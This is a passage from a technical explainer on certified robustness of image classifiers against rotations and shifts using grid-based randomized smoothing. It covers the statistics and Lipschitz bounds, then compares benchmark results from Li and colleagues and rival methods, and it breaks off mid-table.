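Li and colleagues save computing time in a way that creates a different statistical problem. They draw the noisy copies in batches and recompute the lower bound on the radius after each batch. Once the bound exceeds M, they move on to the next grid point. If it is still too low after 10,000 copies, they issue no certificate for the picture. This saves a lot of computing time when the network is confident. At σ = 0.5, a single batch of 256 unanimous copies gives a radius of 0.82 even with the error divided among 556 grid points, so a grid point with M = 0.60 needs about a fortieth of the 10,000 copies.

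A 99.9% confidence bound is valid for one look at a sample whose size was fixed beforehand. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 256, the algorithm checks a weak grid point up to 40 times, and the point could pass by luck each time. If each look used the full 0.1%, the probability of a false certificate could reach 4%. Because the algorithm divides the error by 556, the total is at most 40 × 0.1%/556, or about 0.007%. The grid did not need this division, but it makes up for the repeated looks whenever there are at least as many grid points as looks. A sequential test, such as the one in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, allows for repeated looks by design.

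Early stopping matters because the full computation is large. Drawing 10,000 copies at each of 556 grid points would take 5.56 million network evaluations per picture. The example ImageNet run that Li and colleagues provide with their code uses 10,000 grid points and up to 10,000 copies at each, for up to 100 million evaluations. Even with early stopping, certifying one ImageNet picture against rotations within ±30° took them an average of 39 minutes.

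Hu and colleagues also use 10,000 noisy copies, but their main text gives neither an error probability nor a rule for dividing it among grid points. Huang and colleagues compute a high-confidence lower bound on the detector's score at each grid point. Neither method needs to divide the error among grid points, provided each bound is computed once from a sample of fixed size. However, Huang and colleagues' certificates for the position of a detected car rely on a lower and an upper limit for each of the seven coordinates of a box in space. All 14 limits must hold together, so their error probabilities add up, although the number of grid points still does not matter.

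### What exactly the certificate promises

A picture's certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier gives the class yA to φ(x, α) for every α in S. The 99.9% refers to the random noise drawn during certification. If the radii are valid, every angle is covered, so the 99.9% does not mean that 0.1% of the angles are unsafe.

The promise concerns the smoothed classifier and not the base classifier, which may be wrong at some angles even without noise. A deployed system also cannot compute the smoothed classifier exactly. It takes a vote over a finite number of noisy copies, and a vote can go wrong when the margin is thin. In the three-point example with M = 0.60, the theorem guarantees a majority for yA everywhere, but near α₃ the probability of yA could be as low as

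Φ(1.28 − 0.60/0.5) ≈ 0.53.

If the other 47% all went to one class, that class would win a vote over 100 copies about 23% of the time. With 10,000 copies this would practically never happen. A system that uses far fewer copies in operation than its designers used for certification may therefore give a wrong answer on a picture with a valid certificate.

The input has to be the clean, upright picture because this is a distributional guarantee in the sense of Fischer and colleagues. The algorithm of Li and colleagues also takes the true class as an input and tests whether the classifier predicts it at every grid point, so a misclassified picture cannot pass.

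The certificate holds for one exact function φ, including its interpolation method and black border. Tilting a real camera does not produce exactly φ(x, α), since light and sensor noise change too. The proof allows some such differences. If R is the smallest radius and the adversary may add any pixel change of length r after the rotation, the altered picture lies within M + r of a grid-point picture, so the certificate still holds if M + r < R.

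Li and colleagues use this margin to model an attacker who rotates imprecisely. They also allow brightness changes, for which they add a second kind of noise. The table gives certified accuracy for rotations of up to ±30°.

| Allowed changes | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 63.6% | 30.4% |
| Rotation and ±20% brightness | 61.4% | 26.8% |
| Rotation, ±20% brightness and a pixel change of length 0.05 | 55.2% | 26.6% |

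An extra pixel change of 0.05 uses up much more of the margin on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, because the radii are proportional to the noise level σ, which is 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on ImageNet. The allowance is tiny on both datasets, and it does not make the certificate valid for arbitrary differences between a computed rotation and a real one.

The other two papers place further conditions on φ. Hu and colleagues produce the views from a moving camera by projecting a coloured 3D model of the scene onto the image, and acknowledge that this may differ from real imaging. Huang and colleagues assume that within a small enough piece of the parameter range, the images at the two ends bound how far any image in between can differ. They checked this assumption experimentally but did not prove it, so their second premise, and therefore their certificate, depends on an empirical regularity. Li and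 colleagues prove their bound on M for rotated pictures.

The certificate does not apply outside S, so a classifier may fail at 31° on a picture certified for ±30°. Li and colleagues found no sudden loss of accuracy when they tested attacks beyond the certified range. This is reassuring about those classifiers, but it is the kind of test evidence that certificates were meant to replace.

### Certification and security

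Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. They accept the mathematical guarantee that the prediction will not change if the attacker stays within the certified limit. But they dispute what a user can conclude from a certificate in operation, when nobody knows the true class or whether the input is clean.

Cullen and colleagues point out that a certified radius bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different class. Researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but the two are the same only if the starting input is clean and correctly classified. An adversarial example can also have a certificate, and the radius may then measure the distance back to the correct class. The existence of a certificate therefore does not indicate whether somebody has attacked the input.

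This point applies fully to the grid theorem. Suppose an attacker changes the pixels of a car picture until the smoothed classifier returns "lorry" with high probability. The grid procedure can then rotate the altered picture through ±30° and certify "lorry" at every angle. All three premises hold, so the certificate is valid for the altered picture, and a system that trusts certified inputs would accept that picture.

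Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing where adversarial examples cannot be, and they recommend restricting access to the certificates. Certificates give little extra help to an attacker who uses only rotation, since an attacker who can query the classifier can try many angles. Publishing the radius at every angle would help an attacker more, because the grid point with the smallest radius is a natural starting point for combining a rotation with a small pixel change.

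Cullen and colleagues also object that certificates often address the wrong threat, and their examples of attacks that an ℓ2 ball is unlikely to cover include rotations and translations. Grid certificates resolve this for one-axis transformations. Cullen and colleagues note that a user learns little from a radius of 2 about the risk to a particular input, whereas ±30° is easy to interpret. But grid certificates for one axis still don't cover an attacker who turns the object about a different axis, or rotates and shifts it at once.

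Cullen and colleagues accept the best reply, that partial protection is still protection, but argue that the word "guarantee" encourages users to expect more than the mathematics provides and to neglect other defences, so that certification may become "more security theater than actual security". They also reject the argument that current methods are meant only for specialists, since the people who rely on a model may not know the technical limits.

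Their answer is about how people present and use certificates, but one important use, measuring certified accuracy, is unaffected because it needs true classes and clean pictures only for the test set, where both are available. The 30.4% that Li and colleagues report comes from 500 ImageNet pictures, so allowing for sampling error, the share for similar pictures is probably between 26% and 35%. For at least that share, no angle an attacker chooses within ±30° can cause a mistake.

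A developer can therefore use certified accuracy before deployment to compare classifiers or to decide whether one is robust enough to rotation. But the objection of Cullen and colleagues still applies to using a certificate in operation as a sign that a particular input is safe. They suggest that the only reliable signal for an individual input is the absence of a certificate. For grid certificates, even a missing certificate is ambiguous, because the grid may be too coarse or the bound on M too loose.

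## How grid spacing enters the guarantee

The grid theorem compares the covering error M with the smallest certified radius, R. Grid spacing affects only M. The radius at a grid point is computed from noisy copies of one image, so it does not depend on the distance to the next grid point. A finer grid cannot make the classifier more confident at any angle, but it reduces the distance each radius must cover.

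A finer grid also includes more angles, and one of them may have a smaller radius than any on the old grid. The drop in the smallest radius is limited because nearby angles have similar radii. As the spacing approaches zero, M does too, and in the limit the theorem only requires a positive radius at every angle. If the class probability falls to one half or lower anywhere in the range, no spacing is fine enough to certify the whole range.

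### Shifting an edge by fractions of a pixel

Suppose a greyscale picture is 100 pixels high, with its left half white (1) and its right half black (0). Shifting it right by a fraction of a pixel, with linear interpolation and white filling the gap on the left, changes only the first black column. A quarter-pixel shift turns that column a quarter of the way to white, and a half-pixel shift turns it halfway. Each of the column's 100 pixels changes by one unit per pixel of shift, so the ℓ2 distance between two such shifted pictures is √100 = 10 times the difference between their shifts.

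Now place grid points h pixels apart. The worst shift lies midway between two of them, h/2 from each, so

M = 10 · h/2 = 5h.

With R = 0.64, the smallest radius in the three-point example, the theorem requires h < 0.128. Dividing one pixel of shift into eight intervals of 0.125 pixel satisfies this, with M = 0.625, and takes nine grid points. Seven intervals would give M = 0.71, which exceeds R, so there would be no certificate. At the 0.125-pixel spacing, covering every shift of up to 20 pixels either way takes 321 grid points, compared with 41 for whole-pixel shifts alone.

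Li and colleagues give the general rule in their slides. If every parameter value lies within ε of a grid point, then M is at most ε times the greatest ℓ2 distance the picture can move per unit of the parameter. For an evenly spaced grid, ε is h/2. The number of grid points needed is therefore proportional to the parameter range and to this maximum rate, and inversely proportional to R.

The speed depends on the picture's sharpness, contrast and resolution. If the edge fades from white to black over four pixels instead of one, four times as many pixels change, each a quarter as fast, and the speed falls from 10 to 5. Halving the contrast also halves the speed. Higher resolution raises it. With twice as many pixels in each direction, the edge is 200 pixels long and the same movement spans two pixels, so the speed is 2 × √200 ≈ 28, or 2.8 times as high. Going from the 32-pixel pictures of CIFAR-10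 to the 224-pixel pictures of ImageNet multiplies the speed of a sharp edge by about 18.5. Li and colleagues use a σ ten times as large on ImageNet, which offsets part of this increase.

The way the gap at the border is filled can break the rule. Suppose it is filled with black, and the interpolation returns 0 whenever it needs a point outside the picture, as in Li and colleagues' definition for rotation and scaling. Even the smallest shift to the right then turns the whole white column at the left edge black, a jump of 10 that no grid spacing can remove. Blending the border column gradually with imaginary black pixels outside the picture avoids the jump. Li and colleagues face the same problem when they shrink a picture. They list all the scales at which a jump can occur, at most one for each row and column, and compare the pictures on either side of a jump only with the grid point on that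 side.

### Two grids for rotation

No single rate describes how much a picture changes as it rotates, because pixels farther from the centre move faster and the effect depends on where the edges are. The rate is easy to calculate for the half-black, half-white colour picture with 224 × 224 pixels. For small turns, it is about 29 per degree in ℓ2 distance, so R = 0.64 requires a spacing below 0.044°, or about 1,400 grid points for ±30°. For photographs, Li and colleagues measure distances at many angles and bound how much the picture can change between them.

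They first divide the range from a to b into a coarse grid of N angles α₁, …, α_N with spacing h = (b − a)/(N − 1). These are the grid points of the theorem. For each of them, they define the squared distance

Dᵢ(α) = ‖φ(x, α) − φ(x, αᵢ)‖².

For an angle α between αᵢ and αᵢ₊₁, the squared distance to the nearer of the two grid-point pictures is the smaller of Dᵢ(α) and Dᵢ₊₁(α). The largest value of this minimum over the range is an upper bound on M². Measuring from only one end of each interval would roughly double the bound on M. Squared distances are convenient because they are sums over pixels, so one can bound each pixel's term separately and add the bounds.

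The program then places a fine grid of n angles over each coarse interval, including both ends, with spacing s = h/(n − 1). It rotates the picture to each fine angle and computes Dᵢ and Dᵢ₊₁ there. For the angles between these grid points, it uses a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how much Dᵢ and Dᵢ₊₁ can change per unit of angle.

Suppose one of these functions, D, equals u at one fine point and v at the next. At distance t from the first point, D is at most u + Lt. It is also at most v + L(s − t), because the second point is s − t away. A number that exceeds neither of two limits cannot exceed their average, so

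D ≤ (u + v)/2 + Ls/2,

and t has dropped out. No smaller limit would be safe if u, v and L are all we know, since a function that climbs from u at the full rate L and then falls to v at the same rate peaks at exactly this value. The procedure computes this limit for Dᵢ and for Dᵢ₊₁ and keeps the smaller one. The largest result over all fine gaps in all coarse intervals bounds M², and its square root bounds M.

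In Li and colleagues' rotation formula and pseudocode, the last term is Ls instead of Ls/2. Their scaling formula, in the appendix, has Ls/2. The larger term makes the bound looser, but it is safe because overestimating M can only reduce the number of certificates.

For the shifted edge with a coarse grid spacing of 0.125 pixel, Dᵢ is 100 times the squared offset from the grid point, and its slope never exceeds 25. The true covering error is 0.625.

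| Fine points per interval | Bound on M with Ls/2 | Bound on M with Ls |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.650 | 0.674 |
| 100 | 0.638 | 0.650 |
| 200 | 0.631 | 0.637 |

With R = 0.64 and 100 fine points, the tighter formula gives a certificate and the printed one does not. With 200 fine points, both formulas give a certificate.

The method needs a value of L for each kind of transformation. Hu and colleagues use a different spacing rule for rendered camera views, and Huang and colleagues rely on an assumption about what happens between neighbouring views.

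### How fast a rotated pixel can change

For rotation, Li and colleagues compute L from the upright picture. For every colour value inside the black mask they take a product, and they add the products up:

L = the largest, over all coarse intervals, of Σ 2 · d · c · m.

- The distance d runs from the pixel to the centre of the picture. A pixel in the rotated picture takes its value from a source point in the upright one, and this point travels along a circle as the angle changes. It covers d pixels per radian, so the angles in the formula have to be in radians (60° is 1.047).
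- The local colour range c is the largest difference among the four original pixels around the source point, taken over every place it passes in one coarse interval. If all four have the same value, moving the point between them changes nothing. In general, the interpolated value changes by at most √2 · c per pixel of travel.
- The local maximum m is the largest original value along the same path. Pixel values are never negative, so a pixel's values at two angles in the interval cannot differ by more than m.

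The slope of a squared difference is twice the difference times the slope of the difference. The difference is at most m and its slope at most √2 · d · c, so each pixel should contribute 2√2 · dcm, about 2.83 dcm. The printed formula has only 2dcm because of two errors in the proof that partly cancel. The proof gives the speed of the source point as √2 · d instead of d, and it omits the factor of 2 from squaring.

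The printed constant is nevertheless valid when the coarse grid is reasonably fine. Within one coarse interval of width h, a pixel's value can change by at most √2 · dch, so the slope of its square is at most 4d²c²h. Since c cannot exceed m, this is no more than 2dcm whenever dh is at most one half. The formula therefore holds as long as no source point moves more than half a pixel between neighbouring coarse angles. On CIFAR-10, where d stays below 15.5, any spacing up to 1.8° works, and on ImageNet any spacing up to 0.25°. If the example ImageNet run with 10,000 grid points covers ±30°, its spacing is 0.006°.

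A larger weakness is that the formula overestimates. It allows each pixel to change by its local maximum within one coarse interval, although the picture turns by only a small fraction of a degree. Suppose all 2,220 colour values inside the mask of a CIFAR-10 picture have a local range of 0.1 and a local maximum of 0.5. Then L is about 2,300 per radian. With N = 556 and n = 200 over ±30°, the term Ls is 0.0215, so the printed bound on M is at least √0.0215 ≈ 0.147, however little the picture moves. At σ = 0.05, 10,000 unanimous copies certify a radius of about 0.150, only slightly above that minimum.

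Halving the term lowers this floor to 0.104. Using 4d²c²h for each pixel instead of 2dcm lowers L from about 2,300 to about 20 and the floor to 0.01, with no additional rotations and no calls to the classifier. Pictures with large uniform areas have a smaller L from the start, because c is close to zero there.

### The black mask

A finite L exists only if every pixel value changes continuously with the angle. When a square picture rotates, the source points of some pixels near the corners cross the border, and those pixels jump to the padding value. Li and colleagues therefore blacken every pixel whose distance from the centre is at least half the picture's width, measured between the outermost pixel centres. The source point of each remaining pixel stays at the same distance from the centre at every angle, so it never leaves the picture.

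The mask also limits the certificate to classifiers that receive masked pictures, including the unrotated one, so it doesn't cover a classifier that uses the corners.

In return, the certificate no longer depends on how the corners of a rotated picture are filled. A tilted camera records real scenery there, while image software may fill them with black or a reflection. Li and colleagues point out that the classifier gets the same input in all these cases if the system masks every incoming picture before adding noise. For the same reason, altering only the corners does not help an attacker. The certificate still depends on the interpolation inside the circle, and it assumes that the picture rotates about its own centre. Rotating it about another point also shifts it, which brings outside content into the circle.

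The mask discards information. It removes 284 of the 1,024 pixels (28%) in a 32 × 32 picture and about 22% of the pixels in a 224 × 224 picture, and any object in a corner is lost entirely.

### What the fine grid saves

Rotating a picture takes much less computation than certifying a radius. At a fine point the program only rotates the picture and computes two distances, whereas a coarse point may need up to 10,000 network evaluations. Li and colleagues give N = 556 and n = 200 as a setting for CIFAR-10, which amounts to 110,446 different angles. They certify CIFAR-10 pictures for ±10° and for ±30°, ranges for which 556 coarse angles would be 0.036° and 0.108° apart. Computing the bound on M takes less than two seconds per picture with ten parallel processes, helped by a custom rotation routine that is three to five times as fast as the standard one in the image library OpenCV.

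Li and colleagues argue that a single grid would need N × n certified points for the same accuracy. At 10,000 copies per point, that is about 1.1 billion network evaluations instead of 5.56 million. The comparison is right for a single grid that relies on their Lipschitz constant for squared distances, but the general rule from their slides requires far fewer points. In the CIFAR-10 example with local range 0.1, the top speed is at most 72 per radian. Multiplying this by half the coarse spacing gives M ≤ 0.07 with 556 grid points and no fine grid, which is better than the printed two-grid bound.

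A fine grid is still useful because it measures how much this particular image changes, whereas a bound on the rate of change assumes that every pixel changes as fast as its neighbours allow. With a tighter L, the two-grid bound would come very close to the true covering error.

Increasing the sample size n tightens the bound but cannot bring it below the true M, and it requires only more rotations. Increasing N lowers the true M, but each new coarse point needs its own certified radius. Li and colleagues varied the numbers of samples in an ablation study and found a trade-off between tightness and efficiency.

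### Progressive sampling

Li and colleagues call their batch-by-batch early stopping "progressive sampling". Each batch contains 400 copies on MNIST, 256 on CIFAR-10 and 128 on ImageNet, and the procedure stops processing a picture at the first grid point that fails.

The number of copies a grid point needs depends on the ratio of M to σ. The table gives the class probability the network has to exceed, and the number of copies that suffices if they all agree and the 0.1% error is divided among 556 grid points.

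| M/σ | Class probability needed | Copies needed if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 36 |
| 1.0 | 84.1% | 77 |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 192 |
| 2.0 | 97.7% | 575 |
| 3.0 | 99.87% | 9,793 |

Using too few grid points can therefore increase the total number of copies needed. Doubling the number of grid points halves M, and if this takes M from 3σ to 1.5σ, each point needs about a fiftieth of the copies. Halving M again, to 0.75σ, does not reduce the number of copies per point on CIFAR-10 when all copies agree, because one batch of 256 is already enough. It still helps with pictures that have a lower class probability, because that probability then has to exceed only 77% instead of 93%.

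Grid points that fail take the most computation because the pseudocode has no rule for abandoning them early. If the network is evenly split between two classes at a point, the procedure uses all 10,000 copies before it stops. An upper confidence bound on the radius would reveal such cases after a few batches.

The order of the grid points also affects how soon the procedure finds a failure. It tests the range from one end to the other, so a picture that fails only near +30° is rejected only after passing almost every other test. When designing their attacks, Li and colleagues assumed that harmful angles are more likely near the ends of the range. If so, testing both ends first would find many failures sooner.

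### Several axes at once

A few hundred or a few thousand grid points can cover the range of a single angle. Three such parameters at 556 values each require 556³ points, about 172 million. Li and colleagues took 141 seconds on average to certify a CIFAR-10 picture for rotations within ±30°. If 556 grid points take that long, 172 million would take about 500 days per picture.

The spacing along each axis also usually has to shrink as axes are added. A picture in the middle of a grid cell is half a step from the nearest grid point along every axis, and these distances add up. Suppose the shifted picture also contains a horizontal edge 100 pixels long, and the adversary may shift the picture both sideways and vertically. If the two edges involve different pixels, the covering error is √2 · 5h instead of 5h, and R = 0.64 requires h < 0.091. Covering one pixel of shift along each axis now takes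 13 grid points per axis, or 169 in total, compared with nine for a single axis. A third axis of the same kind would raise the total to 15³ = 3,375.

Some parameters do not need a grid. Li and colleagues place grid points only along the axes for which the composition rule fails, and cover the others with parameter noise. They handle rotation combined with a change of brightness in this way. With brightness noise of standard deviation σb, they certify every brightness change up to b₀ if

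R > √(M² + (σb₀/σb)²).

On ImageNet, σ is 0.5 and both σb and b₀ are 0.2, so brightness alone takes up 0.5 of the radius. If R is still 0.64 after adding the brightness noise, M has to be below 0.40. In the example with one shifted edge, this raises the number of grid points per pixel of shift from nine to 14, far fewer than the 169 needed with a second grid axis. The actual increase is somewhat larger, because the base classifier also has to handle brightness noise, which tends to lower pA and therefore the radius.

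Li and colleagues mainly evaluate single transformations and combinations of two. They note that each additional axis with interpolation requires many more samples, and that combining more than two transformations tends to produce images that even people can hardly recognise.

A general rotation in space has three parameters, two for the direction of the axis and one for the angle. *Transformation-Specific Smoothing for Point Cloud Models* (2022) certifies such rotations for point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points. Rotating points requires no interpolation, and the paper proves that general rotations compose. Its algorithm samples rotations and bounds the remaining error for each input separately. The method's certified accuracy is 69.2% for rotations of up to 10° about any axis.

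## How tight the certificates are on image benchmarks

The main evidence on grid certificates for rotated photographs comes from experiments that Li and colleagues published in November 2021. Later researchers reused the same rotation ranges, and some reused the trained networks, so their results partly check the figures.

### The 2021 experiments

Li and colleagues drew 500 test images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and certified them at the 0.1% error level using up to 10,000 noisy copies per grid point. The pixel noise had σ = 0.12 on MNIST, 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on ImageNet.

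Besides pixel noise and random rotations, their training used random brightness changes and consistency regularisation, which penalises a network for giving different predictions on noisy copies of the same image. They trained from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they started with a 50-layer network (ResNet-50) that other researchers had already made robust to ℓ2 changes, and trained it for two more passes through the data. They did not tune σ or the training settings, and they expect better training to improve the results.

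To measure empirical robust accuracy, they ran three attacks with 100 starting angles each. The first picks angles uniformly at random, and the second picks angles near the ends of the range more often. The third starts from an angle chosen this way and takes ten steps, each towards the neighbouring angle that most increases the classifier's error. The "attacked" columns below give the lowest accuracy under any of the three. The undefended networks have the same architectures but ordinary training.

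| Data and range | Undefended, upright | Undefended, attacked | Smoothed, upright | Smoothed, attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±50° | 98.6% | 11.0% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 88.6% | 65.4% | 83.2% | 76.4% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ±30° | 88.6% | 21.4% | 82.6% | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| ImageNet, ±30° | 74.4% | 37.0% | 46.2% | 37.8% | 30.4% |

The last two columns differ by only four pictures out of 500 on MNIST, by 29 and 28 in the two CIFAR-10 rows, and by 37 on ImageNet. Of the pictures that survived the attacks, the method found a proof for 99% on MNIST, 92% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on ImageNet.

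The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy widens for larger rotations. When Li and colleagues tested the ±30° CIFAR-10 classifier at ±60°, far beyond its training angles, its accuracy was 46.8% under attack and 37.4% certified.

Part of the gap may come from weak attacks. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, ran a dense grid search on the released MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They found accuracies of 98.2% on MNIST, and 74.8% at ±10° and 66.4% at ±30° on CIFAR-10. If these figures hold for the smoothed classifier, the gap at ±30° is 2.8 points instead of 5.6. But their main text does not mention pixel noise, so they may have searched the base classifier. Its accuracy does not limit the accuracy that can be certified for the smoothed classifier.

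Wang and colleagues also report the same three figures as verified accuracy for their own method, GeoRobust, which derives a lower bound from the steepest slope it finds between tested angles. The slope could be steeper elsewhere, so the bound is an estimate, not a proof. Wang and colleagues could not reload the ImageNet networks, so the largest gap remains unchecked.

### Rival methods on the same ranges

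Li and colleagues compare their certified accuracy with that of four other methods. The Interval method bounds each pixel separately, DeepG uses linear bounds on the rotated pixels, and Semantify-NN expresses the rotation as extra network layers. DistSPT is Fischer and colleagues' nested smoothing method.

| Method | MNIST, ±50° | CIFAR-10, ±10° | CIFAR-10, ±30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid certificates | 97.4% | 70.6% | 63.6% |
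| DeepG | at most 85.8% | 62.5% | 10.6% |
| Interval | at most 6.0% | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Semantify-NN | at most 92.5% | – | at most 49.4% |
| DistSPT | 82% | 37% | 22% |

The figures come from different settings. The MNIST figures for DeepG and Interval are for ±30°, so they are only upper bounds for ±50°. Li and colleagues ran both methods on the networks supplied with DeepG's code, with about 1,000 seconds per image. They had no code for Semantify-NN, only its published average certified angle. If the average on MNIST is 46.24°, at most 46.24/50 = 92.5% of images can reach 50°, and the true share may be much lower.

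The DistSPT figures come from the variant with a separate error bound for each image. Its 16% against random attacks is the only ImageNet figure from a competing method.

The table therefore compares whole systems, including their networks and training, and does not isolate how tight the certificates are. The lead over DeepG is modest at ±10° and very large at ±30°.

*GSmooth* (2022), a later smoothing method that trains a second network to imitate the rotation, did not improve on these results. It reports 95.7% on MNIST at ±50° and 65.6% on CIFAR-10 at ±10°. On CIFAR-100, a version with a hundred classes, it reaches 33.2% at ±10°, against 36.7% for the method of Li and colleagues. The paper suggests that Li and colleagues' more elaborate Lipschitz bound may explain the difference. That can't be the whole explanation for CIFAR-10, because the *GSmooth* classifier scores only 68.4% under attack,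 so even a perfect certificate for it would fall short of the 70.6% that Li and colleagues' method certifies. A looser bound may have contributed indirectly, by requiring more noise.

### How much the bound on M matters

Li and colleagues isolated the effect of the covering error by using four different grids to certify CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to ±10° combined with brightness changes of up to 10%.

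| Grid points | Fine points per interval | Average bound on M | Certified, σ = 0.05 | Certified, σ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 | 2,000 | 0.050 | 70.2% | 61.2% |
| 556 | 200 | 0.131 | 42.0% | 60.4% |
| 56 | 2,000 | 0.322 | 1.2% | 29.2% |
| 56 | 200 | 0.499 | 0.0% | 3.4% |

The first two rows use the same classifier and grid points, so they have the same true covering error. At σ = 0.05, a tighter bound on that error adds 28 points of certified accuracy. The finer grid's extra rotations add about 20 seconds per picture, but average certification time falls from 490 to 62 seconds because each grid point passes after fewer noisy copies.

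The four averages also show roughly how much slack remains. In the bound on M², the part due to real distances between images shrinks with the square of the coarse spacing, and the Lipschitz term in proportion to the fine spacing. Fitting both parts to the first two rows gives a true covering error of about 0.03 for 556 grid points. The same fit predicts bounds of 0.325 and 0.504 for the last two rows, close to the reported 0.322 and 0.499. Even the best bound in the table is therefore about two thirds too large, mainly because the Lipschitz constant is loose.

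### Where the ImageNet accuracy goes

On ImageNet, accuracy falls by 44 points, from 74.4% for the undefended network on upright pictures to 30.4% certified:

- 28.2 points disappear before anyone rotates a picture, because the smoothed classifier gets only 46.2% of upright pictures right.
- Attacks take another 8.4 points.
- The remaining 7.4 points are pictures that survived the attacks but have no proof.

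Pixel noise is the main cause of the first loss. Li and colleagues smoothed ImageNet classifiers over brightness or translation without pixel noise, and these classifiers kept 72.2% and 73.0% accuracy, respectively, on upright pictures.

Noise is only part of the cause. Cohen and colleagues' classifiers scored 67% on unmodified pictures with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1.0. The rotation classifiers scored 55.6% and 32.2% at the same noise levels, about 12 points less. They also had to learn rotated pictures, lost the corners to the black mask, and started from a network trained for ℓ2 robustness, which usually lowers benign accuracy. By this rough comparison, noise alone accounts for 16 or 17 of the 28 points.

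In return for this loss, smoothing on ImageNet provides a proof but almost no gain in measured robustness. The undefended network was 37.0% accurate under the adaptive attacks, only four pictures fewer than the smoothed one. At uniformly random angles, it scored 40.0%, slightly above the smoothed classifier's 37.8%. On CIFAR-10 at ±30°, smoothing provides a proof and also raises accuracy under attack from 21.4% to 69.2%, but it lowers accuracy on upright pictures by six points.

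Some of that CIFAR-10 gain probably comes from training on rotated pictures. The experiments do not include a network trained on rotations without noise, so they cannot separate the two effects.

Li and colleagues explain the ImageNet result by saying that rotation alone is too weak an attack, even on an undefended model. When the attacker can also change the brightness by up to 20%, the undefended model's accuracy falls to 21.2%, while the smoothed model's accuracy is 36.8%.

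### Choosing σ

Li and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment with half and with twice the noise.

| σ | Benign accuracy | Certified, ±30° | Certified share of correct pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55.6% | 9.8% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 46.2% | 30.4% | 66% |
| 1.0 | 32.2% | 20.0% | 62% |

With little noise, the classifier recognises more pictures but can rarely certify them. Certifying a picture with M = 0.6 requires a class probability above 99.2% at σ = 0.25, 88.5% at σ = 0.5 and 72.6% at σ = 1.0. Sampling with 10,000 grid points also limits the radius to about 0.74 at σ = 0.25, so a picture with a larger M can't be certified however good the network is.

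With heavy noise the threshold is easy to reach, but the classifier labels only 32.2% of upright images correctly, and certified accuracy cannot exceed that. The share of correctly classified images that receive a certificate also stops rising, because noise lowers the class probability even on images the classifier still recognises. Each σ in the experiment is twice the previous one, so the best value may lie between two tested values.

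On CIFAR-10 at ±30°, the smallest σ gave the highest certified accuracy, with 63.6% at σ = 0.05, 62.0% at 0.09 and 59.0% at 0.12. On MNIST, the choice of σ made almost no difference.

The best σ depends on how tight the bound on M is. In the four-grid experiment, σ = 0.05 gave the best result with the tightest bound, but σ = 0.12 did better with every looser bound. A tighter bound on ImageNet might therefore certify a few more pictures at σ = 0.5 and also make a smaller σ practical, which could recover some of the accuracy lost on upright pictures.

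### Translation without a grid

For translation, Li and colleagues replace the grid and pixel noise with random whole-pixel shifts, a form of parameter noise. On ImageNet, with shifts of up to 100 pixels in any direction, the smoothed classifier has an accuracy of 73.0% on unmodified pictures and 69.2% under attack, and a certified accuracy of 50.0%. Compared with rotation, accuracy on unmodified pictures barely drops, but the gap between attacked and certified accuracy is much larger, at 19 percentage points.

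The gap is large because the noise is small compared with the range. The noise has a standard deviation of 30 pixels, so a shift of 100 pixels is 3.3 standard deviations, and a certificate requires a class probability of at least 99.96%. With a standard deviation of 40 pixels, the requirement drops to 99.4% and certified accuracy rises to 55.4%. With 20 pixels, certified accuracy is zero because the range is five standard deviations, which can't be certified with 100,000 copies even if all of them are assigned the same class.

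These figures are not strictly proven because of the border error with reflection padding. When Li and colleagues instead checked every whole-pixel shift on their trained networks, they found that 43.2% of ImageNet pictures were robust.

### Running times

Using one Tesla T4 graphics card, Li and colleagues took an average of 20 seconds to certify an MNIST image against rotation and 53 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image at ±10°. An ImageNet image took 39 minutes, so the 500 test images take almost two weeks. Certifying against translation needs no grid and took under three minutes per ImageNet image.

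GeoRobust is far faster, taking 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 seconds on ImageNet, although Wang and colleagues used a newer GPU and their bound is an estimate. The 1,201 seconds they quote for the grid method on ImageNet is for scaling, and rotation takes about twice as long.

Recent work on pixel noise may shorten these times. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The method passes the noise through a locally linear approximation of the network. The same speed-up at every grid point would reduce 39 minutes to about four. The paper describes its certificates as statistically sound, but the grid theorem needs a true lower bound on each radius, so the method would have to control the approximation error at every grid point.

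### Would a denoiser raise the figures?

Much of the ImageNet loss comes from classifying noisy pictures, so one remedy is to remove the noise first. Diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, learn to do this. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes adding Gaussian noise to the input, removing it with a pretrained diffusion model, and passing the result to an ordinary classifier. The denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier, so the radius formula and the grid theorem apply unchanged.

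A diffusion model is trained on pictures of the form √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. To match pixel noise of size σ, one chooses a so that √((1 − a)/a) = σ and multiplies the noisy picture by √a. If the model estimates the noise as ε̃, the cleaned picture is

x + σ(ε − ε̃).

A perfect estimate would return the original picture. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) shows on 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures that the remaining error grows with σ, so the classifier receives pictures unlike those it was trained on. The paper's remedy is to search for noise that leaves the cleaned picture especially hard to classify, and to train the classifier on those cases.

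The table gives ImageNet results for three classifiers at σ = 0.5, the noise level used in the rotation experiments. All three classifiers take their input from the same denoiser.

| Classifier | Benign accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
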